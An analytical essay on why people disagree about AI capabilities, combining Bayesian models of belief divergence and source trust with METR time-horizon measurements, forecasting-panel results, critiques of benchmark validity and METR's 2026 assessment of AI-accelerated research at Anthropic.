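The basic model has two possible states of the world, A and B, and a long public series of signals. Here, A could mean that the AI has general ability and B that it doesn't, with each signal being a passed or failed test. In the standard version, everyone is certain how often the AI would pass in each state, say 80% of the time in A and 20% in B. Anyone who watches enough tests can then tell the state from the pass rate.

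Acemoglu and colleagues let people be unsure of these rates. Each person has one probability distribution for the long-run pass rate in state A and another for state B. Call their densities f_A and f_B. After enough tests everyone knows the actual rate, r, and a person's belief settles at

P(A | r) / P(B | r) = [f_A(r) / f_B(r)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

This is Bayes' rule with the whole series of tests treated as one piece of evidence. At a pass rate of 80%, f_A(r) / f_B(r) is 5 for Ana and one half for Ben. They can learn r from the tests but not this ratio, because the world is only ever in one state and nobody can observe the pass rate that the other state would have produced.

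People who are unsure of the rates can also lose trust in the tests, which is impossible in the standard version. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a university president deciding on a promotion in a field she doesn't know. The department chair tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work, and the candidate has three papers in it. Two more papers would make her more enthusiastic, but 2,000 more would make her start to doubt what the chair said about the journal. Similarly, when a model scores higher than should be possible given a benchmark's broken questions, someone who sees the score may begin to doubt the benchmark.

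Acemoglu and colleagues prove that however little two people doubt the tests, their doubt can take a form that leaves both almost certain they will end up far apart. In an example adapted from theirs, Ana initially thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a model has general ability, and Ben thinks the chance is one-third. Ana expects a model with general ability to pass 81% of tests and one without it to pass 19%. Ben expects 79% and 21%. Each is 99% sure that the tests work as they expect, and gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the pass rate is unrelated to ability and could be anything. The model then passes 81% of the tests.

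| Tests | Passes | Ana | Ben | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33 |
| 10 | 8 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 810 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | 4,050 | over 99.9% | 88.8% | 11 |
| 7,500 | 6,075 | over 99.9% | 47.7% | 52 |
| 10,000 | 8,100 | over 99.9% | 34.3% | 66 |

Ten tests convince both of them, and after a thousand they still agree almost completely. But after several thousand, Ben can tell that the rate is not the 79% he expected. Chance would almost never produce even a two-point difference in so large a sample, so his 1% doubt, that the pass rate has nothing to do with ability, becomes the better explanation. In that case the tests gave him no reason to change his mind, and he returns to one-third. A smaller doubt only delays this. Ben is back at 50% after about 7,300 tests with a doubt of 1%, and after about 15,000 with a doubt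 of one in a million.

Before the tests begin, each of them is 99% sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other won't. In another of the paper's examples, this belief leads an optimistic buyer to put off buying an asset. The buyer expects the coming information to prove the asset valuable without convincing the seller, who will then still accept a low price.

Acemoglu and colleagues also prove in general that if the doubts are small enough, two people's beliefs will stay as close as you like for as long as you like before they diverge. In one calculation, again with priors of two-thirds and one-third, both people know the relevant probabilities to about three decimal places. The expected gap between their beliefs shrinks at first, then starts to grow quickly after about 30 signals. It grows from its initial 1/3 to nearly 5/9 because each person expects to become certain while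 the other returns to their prior.

Hardly anyone could say within two points how many tests a generally able model should pass, so the table shows a possible case rather than a typical one. Disputes over benchmarks look more like the opening case, in which Ana and Ben never agreed on what an 80% pass rate would show.

How much a score changes someone's mind depends on the shape of their uncertainty as well as its size. Suppose Ben thinks a model is equally likely to have general ability or lack it, and expects a pass rate of 60% if it has it and 40% if it doesn't. The actual rate is 90%, as Ana had expected from a model with general ability. That is 30 points above what Ben expected if the model has general ability and 50 points above if it doesn't. If his uncertainty about each rate follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a 50-point gap is about 3,000 times less probable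 than a 30-point gap, and he becomes almost certain that the model has general ability. If his uncertainty has fat tails, so that the density falls only with the square of the distance from the rate he expected, the 50-point gap is just 2.8 times less probable, and he becomes only 74% confident. Narrowing the normal curve would make Ben even more certain, but narrowing the fat-tailed one would leave him at 74%.

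Agreement generally holds despite small doubts if the tails are thin, like those of a normal curve, and fails if they are fat. Fat tails often arise when people don't know how uncertain to be, for example when they are unsure of a normal curve's width. Most people's expectations about AI test scores seem to be like this.

This model of disagreement is limited mainly because it includes only one kind of evidence. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 83% chance that an AI has general ability, and Ben thinks there is a 33% chance. They then learn that the AI has done a week of someone's job to the employer's satisfaction, which both consider four times as likely if it has general ability than if it doesn't. Ana moves to 95% and Ben to 67%, which cuts the gap from 50 percentage points to about 29. For a disagreement like theirs to last, other kinds of evidence must be scarce, or people must also disagree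 about what that evidence shows.

### METR's time horizon

Much of the argument about the pace of AI progress concerns a single chart. As Understanding AI explains, there is no obvious way to compare scores across different benchmarks, which makes it hard to track progress over many years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the time horizon as a solution. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve for each model that gives the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

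log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The 50% time horizon is the task length t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β). A model's chance of success can still vary between tasks of that length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

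The 50% horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

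The exact horizons are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that the 12-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) has estimated that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

The growth rate looks more secure than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with various treatments of the human times. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The choice of tasks affected the doubling time more. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

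In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) don't dispute the exponential growth either, but they question whether every doubling represents the same improvement. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and compared this with how long it takes people. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI barely rises with length. An increase in an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They also report that 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates, because METR had no valid timings for those tasks.

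### Whether time horizons measure ability at real work

Most critics accept the trend but question its construct validity, meaning whether the test measures what people take it to measure. Some people treat the time horizon as a measure of how much work AI can take over, which METR itself advises against. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. The people whose times it uses also know little about the project beforehand, so an eight-hour task in the test is closer to a day's work for a new hire than for an experienced employee. Horizons also vary widely by type of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

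In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart badly misleads people about current abilities. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of AI. He estimated that the best model on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's measure. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

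Part of this gap may come from Naam's method. He extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI capability, so it is not a METR measurement. Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection he discusses. If 15% of the tasks employees give a model are impossible, the model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon of any length. But it would be surprising if these problems accounted for a hundredfold difference.

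OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. A skeptic can point out that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answers. Progress on METR's original tasks, which a computer can score, might then overstate progress elsewhere. An enthusiast can reply that employees' requests are often vague and that models will get better at handling them too.

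Other tests of open-ended work favor the skeptic's view of what models can do now. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organization's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its own capability index. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend gives the enthusiast more support. According to Newsroom America, METR now describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

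More complete evidence can still be hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that few outsiders have seen. Much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it.

### Agreement about this year and disagreement about later

The model of Acemoglu and colleagues implies that people with plenty of shared data should agree more about future scores than about what the scores show. A survey from spring 2026 looks at first like an example. It was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers collected between April 20 and May 11. When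 the survey began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The groups' median forecasts of the horizon in 2026 were within half an hour of one another, but their median dates for it to reach eight hours were up to nine years apart. If each of those dates falls in the middle of the year, the superforecasters' two medians imply that the horizon doubles about every 15 months after 2026. The experts' medians imply a doubling time of 34 months, and the public's imply more than seven years. These figures are rough because each group's two medians come from separate questions and may be different people's forecasts.

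The near-term forecasts already looked low before the survey closed. On May 8, METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If horizons have since doubled every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon passed eight hours in October and was between 10 and 11 hours by late November. Even at the older pace of doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, before any group's median date. Faisal gives no success rate for GPT-6 Astra's work week, so that figure doesn't establish whether the 80% horizon has passed eight hours. If the work week is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is shorter.

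Cotra, a forecaster who followed the field closely, also guessed too low. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be above 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra's work week is a 50% horizon, it is already close to the top of her range.

The panel's answers support the theory less than they seem to. The date on which the horizon reaches eight hours is a future test result, so people who agreed about all future scores would also agree about that date, even if they disagreed about what the scores mean. Disagreement about the growth rate would produce the same pattern. If one person expects a doubling every four months and another expects one every seven, their forecasts would differ by a factor of less than 2 after eight months, but by a factor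 of about 35 after four years. Everyone in the survey also started from the same figure of 1.5 hours, which may have pulled their near-term answers together. Members of the public have also probably seen less of the evidence than the experts have.

The panel also repeated an earlier question about AI's importance by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, like agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. All three groups moved up, so none polarized. The gap between the two well-informed groups, experts and superforecasters, halved, as one would expect from the older theorems, while the gap between experts and the public grew by about a fifth. The public may have moved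 less because it gives the evidence less weight or because it has seen less of it.

A better test of the theory would measure what people expect a model to score, how likely they think that score would be if the model had general ability and if it didn't, and what they believe after seeing the result. The panel's questions about time horizons and AI's importance don't measure these separately. The test would also have to show everyone the same results, so that any remaining gap between groups couldn't come from one group knowing more than another.

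### Performance and competence

Many of these arguments rest on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. The distinction applies to other skills too. Someone who knows how to multiply may still get a long multiplication wrong without paper, and a child who has memorized that 7 times 8 is 56 will answer that question correctly without knowing how to multiply. So neither success nor failure proves whether someone has a competence.

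Examiners can usually infer a person's wider ability from an exam score, because people have similar memories and attention spans and their abilities tend to go together. Anyone who passes a law exam can almost certainly count the objects in a photograph. An AI's abilities don't go together in this way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes them as "jagged", since leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in a long task. A high exam score is therefore weaker evidence of wider ability in an AI than in a person, even if the AI has never seen the questions.

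Failures on easy tasks can mislead people too. Someone may assume that anything able to solve hard problems can also count, and so take a counting failure as proof that the model never understood the hard problems. That assumption holds for people, but an AI might miscount objects in a picture because it perceives images poorly, and still be good at mathematics. For this reason, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that a fair comparison of people and machines must allow for the limits of both.

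The distinction between competence and performance can also be used to explain away any result. An enthusiast could call every failure a lapse in performance, and a skeptic could call every success performance without competence. To be useful, a claim about competence has to make a prediction that could turn out to be false. The claim that models knew the method for Tower of Hanoi but made too many small mistakes met this standard, and the million-move experiment confirmed its prediction.

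### When people disagree only about a word

Some disputes over AI's abilities disappear once people define their terms. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. At about the same time, METR's longest 50% horizon was about five hours, ten times as long. Both statements can be true of the same systems, because "reliably" means a much higher success rate than 50%.

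The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for such cases in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two sides try to state their disagreement without using the disputed word. If they can't, the dispute was probably only about the word. Chalmers's opening example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people argue over whether the man goes around the squirrel. Once everyone accepts that he passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never from its front to its side and its back, they have nothing left to argue about.

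The dispute over "reasoning" partly fails this test. Suppose a skeptic uses the word for applying a rule correctly however long the problem is, and an enthusiast uses it for working through steps to solve an unfamiliar problem. They can agree that the models in Apple's study solved small puzzles and broke down on larger ones, and if they stop using the word, they have nothing left to dispute about those results. They may still disagree about whether next year's models will solve the larger puzzles without help, or whether a model can handle a job nobody trained it to do. Better definitions won't settle those disagreements, because they are about the world. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that models will fail on material absent from their training text also passes the test, since it can turn out to be false whatever anyone means by "reasoning".

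"Understanding" is a harder case. Some people use it for the ability to apply information correctly in new situations, others for a connection between words and the things they refer to, and others for a conscious experience of grasping something. Two people could agree about everything an AI can do and still disagree about whether it is conscious. Their disagreement wouldn't be merely verbal just because they couldn't state it in simpler words. Chalmers allows that some concepts may be too basic for anyone to restate in other terms, and consciousness is a plausible example. People who agree about what an AI will do can still forecast its test scores or economic effects without settling whether it is conscious.

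"Intelligence" has the same problem. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six definitions, from scores on IQ tests to the ability to predict, and proposes one that combines predicting accurately with benefiting from the predictions. Chen hopes this will end the long debate about how intelligent AI is. But the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on probability, which Chen uses as a model, suggests a different remedy. Carnap found that scholars who argued about "probability" were using the word for two concepts, how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. He concluded that no broader concept covered both, and gave each its own name. Separate names for the abilities that people call intelligence would probably prevent more confusion than a single definition, especially if AI's abilities remain as uneven as they are now.

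A precise definition can still help people compare forecasts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. But the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year in which more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists. Someone who expects the system in 2040, followed by five years of argument over whether it qualifies, should answer 2045.

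## Unequal trust in sources and unequal access to evidence

Ana and Ben disagreed about what a pass rate showed, but they had both seen the tests and believed the results. Most people who argue about AI hear about results from a company, a journalist or a stranger online, and have to decide how much to believe. They never see some of the most informative evidence, because companies keep it secret.

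### How doubt about a source weakens a report

Suppose a laboratory announces that its AI has made a scientific breakthrough. A reliable laboratory would announce this if the breakthrough were real and never otherwise. An unreliable one has an 80% chance of announcing it whether or not it is real. If a reader gives a probability of ρ that the laboratory is reliable, the announcement's likelihood ratio is

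[ρ + 0.8 × (1 − ρ)] / [0.8 × (1 − ρ)] = 1 + ρ / [0.8 × (1 − ρ)]

A reader who thinks the laboratory is 90% likely to be reliable gets a likelihood ratio of about 12, while one who puts it at 30% gets about 1.5. If both initially gave the breakthrough a 10% chance, the first moves to 58% and the second to 15%. They now differ by 43 percentage points, although both read the same announcement and followed Bayes' rule.

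As with contaminated test scores, distrust can make a company's announcement of a breakthrough almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the announcement evidence against the breakthrough. Someone who becomes more doubtful after the announcement must think the company is more likely to announce a false breakthrough than a real one.

The announcement also affects how much each reader trusts the laboratory. Someone who gave the breakthrough a 10% chance would expect a reliable laboratory to announce it with only 10% probability, compared with 80% for an unreliable one. After the announcement, the first reader's trust drops from 90% to 53% and the second's from 30% to 5%. An enthusiast who had given the breakthrough a 90% chance would trust the laboratory slightly more than before. Unless someone confirms the result, the laboratory's next surprising claim will have even less effect on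 the skeptic. If outsiders confirm it, the second reader's trust rises to 35%.

People can verify some results without trusting the company that reports them. For example, they don't have to take Anthropic's word that the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but they do have to rely on its account of how much of the work the AI did.

### Polarization from trust alone

*The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (Henderson and Gebharter, 2021) models a reliable source as one that always reports the truth and an unreliable source as one that reports at random. People may differ in how much they trust each source, but their trust doesn't depend on what they believe about the claim. Under these assumptions, a single report moves everyone's beliefs in the same direction, but two conflicting reports can move them further apart.

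In an AI version of their main example, a company reports that its model can do a certain job, and a university team reports that it can't. Everyone agrees that an unreliable source would give a favorable report 40% of the time.

| | Enthusiast | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company is reliable | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that the university team is reliable | 40% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of the two reports together | 2.25 | 0.76 |
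| Belief that the model can do the job, before | 75% | 25% |
| Belief afterward | 87% | 20% |

The likelihood ratios depend only on trust, not on either person's opinion of the model. If both had started at 50%, the same reports would have moved one to 69% and the other to 43%. If the person who trusts the company had been the skeptic, the reports would have brought the two closer together, to 43% and 70%.

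Reports from two sources can move people in opposite directions only if those people disagree about which source deserves more trust. General cynicism doesn't have this effect, because people who trust both sources equally can't be moved in opposite directions, even if one person trusts both much more than the other does. Even when people disagree about which source to trust more, they may not polarize. If every combination of trust levels were equally common, polarization would occur in at most a quarter of cases. Henderson and Gebharter concede that their model is a doubtful explanation of the death-penalty experiment, because the students had no reason to trust one invented study more than the other before reading them. The model seems to fit AI better, because people have had years to form opinions of the companies and their critics.

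Henderson (2026) concludes in *Polarization and Disagreement* that differences in trust can make people's views diverge even if they agree about everything else. But in this model, a person who trusts the company is also an enthusiast only by coincidence, so the model doesn't explain why the two often go together in the actual dispute.

### Simulated scientists who discount their opponents

One explanation is that people judge a source partly by whether it agrees with them. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) simulates communities of 2 to 20 scientists who do this. The scientists choose between an old method that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better, though they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that the new method is better. In every round, those who are more than 50% confident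 try the new method a fixed number of times, while the rest use the old one, which gives no new information. Everyone then sees all the results. If the scientists all take one another's results at face value, they always end up agreeing, usually on the truth.

O'Connor and Weatherall then made the scientists doubt results from colleagues who disagreed with them. A scientist who hears of a result E gives a probability of c that it really happened, and averages over the two possibilities:

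new belief = c × P(new method is better | E) + (1 − c) × P(new method is better | not-E)

The value of c depends on the distance d between the two scientists' beliefs and on a multiplier m, which sets how quickly trust falls:

c = 1 − min(1, m × d) × [1 − P(E)]

Here P(E) is the probability the listener gave the result before hearing the report. Two scientists with the same belief trust each other completely. Once m × d reaches 1, c equals P(E) and the listener ignores the report. If m is 2, this happens when the two scientists' beliefs are 50 percentage points apart.

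In one of the paper's examples, one scientist is 60% confident in the new method and another is 30% confident. The first tries it ten times and it works seven times, which should raise both scientists' confidence. The first rises to 88%. The second would have risen to 68% with full trust in the first, but reaches only 45% with m at 2. Both became more confident, yet the gap between them grew from 30 points to 43. Had the second scientist started at 20%, they would have reached only 27% under the same rule. The gap would then be 61 points, too wide for the second scientist to learn anything more from the first.

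About half of all runs ended in stable camps, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the error, though O'Connor and Weatherall warn that these percentages depend heavily on the settings they chose. When stable camps form, one is more than 99% sure that the new method is better, while the other has stopped testing it and no longer listens to anyone who does. Stable camps require m to be above 1, so that some scientists can be too far apart in their beliefs to influence each other. At exactly 1, everyone eventually agrees, but it takes two or three times as long as with full trust. Stronger mistrust also leaves more scientists with the wrong belief. In a harsher version of the model, scientists treat a result from a colleague with distant beliefs as a reason to believe the opposite, which drives the doubters' confidence in the new method below 1%.

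The simulation can't show that AI skeptics are wrong, because O'Connor and Weatherall made the new method better from the start. It does suggest that mistaken belief in a new method is easier to correct than mistaken doubt. People who wrongly believe in a method keep using it and should find out that it doesn't work, while people who wrongly dismiss it stop trying it and so depend on reports from people they don't trust. This assumes that users can tell whether a method is working, but the programmers in METR's 2025 trial wrongly thought AI was saving them time. Mistaken enthusiasm about AI may therefore last longer than it does in the simulation.

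All the simulated scientists are honest, so ignoring one of them is always a loss. In reality some sources mislead people on purpose, as the tobacco industry did about smoking, and a community that couldn't discount them would do worse. O'Connor and Weatherall consider judging people by their beliefs a defensible shortcut, though they don't claim it is fully rational. Their example of a real split is a long dispute among doctors over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each distrusts the other's research. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence.

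### How separate questions become linked

In a second set of simulations in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) gave each scientist two unrelated questions and made trust between scientists depend on their beliefs about both. If two scientists agree completely on the second question but are at opposite extremes on the first, the distance between their beliefs is 1, and when m is 1 or more, they ignore each other's evidence on both questions.

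In the clearest case, half of the scientists are already certain of one answer to the first question and half are certain of the other. They then begin to study the second question with random starting beliefs. When they divide over that question too, the new split tends to follow the old one. Which camp ends up on which side varies from run to run, because nothing about the first question favors either answer to the second. The splits also tend to line up when the scientists start without firm beliefs on either question. If mistrust is very strong, the community may break into four camps, one for each combination of answers, and the link between the two questions weakens.

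This offers another reason why people's views on AI's performance, generality, pace and impact tend to go together. In Danenberg's account, people become polarized on several issues after learning that the answers are related, but Weatherall and O'Connor's scientists become polarized without learning this. If AI skeptics and enthusiasts behave like these scientists, someone who rejects a company's warnings about danger may also dismiss its capability results, even if those results are sound.

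The two explanations are hard to tell apart because questions about AI are related. A person who doubts that AI can reason has good grounds to doubt that it will transform the economy. If skeptics and enthusiasts also divided over a question unrelated to AI's abilities, such as the effects of social media on teenagers, trust or group identity would be a more likely explanation than logic.

### What different users see

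Someone who has stopped trusting reports about AI can still try it themselves, but what they learn depends on which system they use and what they use it for. In *The AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) compare a typical mid-career manager with a data scientist at Anthropic. The manager has little time to experiment, uses AI mainly as a search engine and to polish emails, and doesn't understand the hype. The data scientist watches AI improve all day and is sometimes frightened by what it does.

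An earlier forum essay, *Bimodal AI Beliefs*, explains how such a gap could grow. A new user hears large claims about a chatbot, asks it harder and harder questions until it gets one wrong, and dismisses it as a toy. Someone who uses it for work learns how to ask, notices errors sooner, and comes to think more highly of it, forgiving the errors because the tool is useful overall. The essay adds that most people use only free models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many of them first saw a model that works through a problem before answering.

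Neither piece gives data, and both describe types of people rather than actual people. METR's measurements do show that the systems differ enough to matter. If the length of software task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a year-old model can handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest model can. Watching the older model fail therefore teaches a person very little about the newer one. Chatbots and agents also provide different evidence. A chatbot's user has to judge whether an answer is right, while an agent's user may get a program that either works or doesn't.

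Occupation matters for a similar reason. *Bimodal AI Beliefs* singles out software development as work where AI is especially useful, and METR found much shorter time horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A programmer and a philosopher could each test the same model carefully on their own work and reach opposite opinions, and both could be right about that work. They would be wrong only if they assumed that other people's work is like theirs.

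*Bimodal AI Beliefs* predicted that the two groups would come together, probably soon, once AI's abilities became undeniable. More than a year later, VandeHei and Allen still found them far apart.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The widest gap in access is between people inside the leading companies and everyone else. VandeHei and Allen note that staff work with new models weeks before the public does and see early training data on future models months ahead. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows unusually clearly how much this matters, because METR's researchers were outsiders who got access inside the company and reported what they could.

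METR's study of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

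METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

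Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up in AI progress. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

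METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

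A reader's trust in METR limits how much the redacted evidence should persuade them. Suppose the hidden data settle whether there was a large speed-up, so a reliable evaluator would certainly get it right. A skeptic about pace thinks METR is 80% likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable evaluator would report a large speed-up half the time, whether or not there was one. If METR reports a large speed-up, the skeptic's likelihood ratio is 1 + 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.2), or 9. A skeptic who had given a large speed-up a 10% chance should then move to 50%, while anyone who had seen the data would be certain. The actual data don't settle the question, since METR and Anthropic researchers were both very unsure how to interpret them.

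### When the public version leaves something out

Anthropic's reports show how readers of a public document can get a different impression from readers of a private one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR had read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR used data in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

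The two versions are consistent, but someone who read only the public one could reasonably have ruled out a doubling that the company itself thought plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also concluded that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones.

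Unreleased models also change how the trend looks. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could fairly claim that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks adding Anthropic's internal models to the same chart makes that claim untenable.

METR's findings surprised many people, including, by Mowshowitz's account, METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial speed-up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz barely changed his mind, because he had already believed people inside the companies who had been saying for months that their private information pointed to fast progress. He had no more access than other outsiders, but trusting the insiders more gave him much of the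 benefit of access. That trust would have misled him if the insiders had been wrong or if the companies' financial interests had biased what they said.

### Google DeepMind's different account

A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organization.

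Both accounts could be right. Anthropic may depend more on AI for its research, or the two indexes may measure different things. If other companies sped up less than Anthropic, that might also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included their models. Or one of the companies may have misjudged its own progress. This is harder to dismiss because, in an interview published less than two months after the report, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). His view may have changed with newer models, but outsiders have no data to check this.

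Anyone asking whether AI is speeding up AI research across the industry therefore has two conflicting reports, as in Henderson and Gebharter's model. A reader who gives more weight to an outside evaluator will lean toward METR, while one who suspects evaluators of sharing the companies' assumptions may prefer DeepMind's more modest account. Each reader could become more confident after reading both reports.

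### Different questions about the same material

Even if everyone had the same documents, they might not learn the same things from them. The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that nobody can take in everything in front of them. People notice the answers to the questions they ask, and those questions often depend on what they see.

Suppose a skeptic and an enthusiast read the same 100 answers from an AI model. Half of the answers contain an error and half contain a clever idea, independently of each other. Both readers start out thinking that any given answer has a 50% chance of containing each. The skeptic notices every error, but when an answer has none, the skeptic thinks about whether it is clever and never considers whether it has an error. The skeptic is then certain of an error in 50 answers and still gives a 50% chance of one in each of the other 50, for an estimate of 75 answers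 with errors. The enthusiast notices every clever idea and overestimates their number in the same way, even though everything both readers noticed was true.

The effect is smaller when the habit is weaker. If the skeptic checks for errors in 90% of the answers that contain one and in half of those that don't, the estimate is 60 errors. In Dorst's version, about a professor who is sometimes insightful and sometimes aggressive, after 100 comments a typical critic is more than 99% sure that over 55% of the comments are aggressive, while a typical fan thinks this only about 10% likely.

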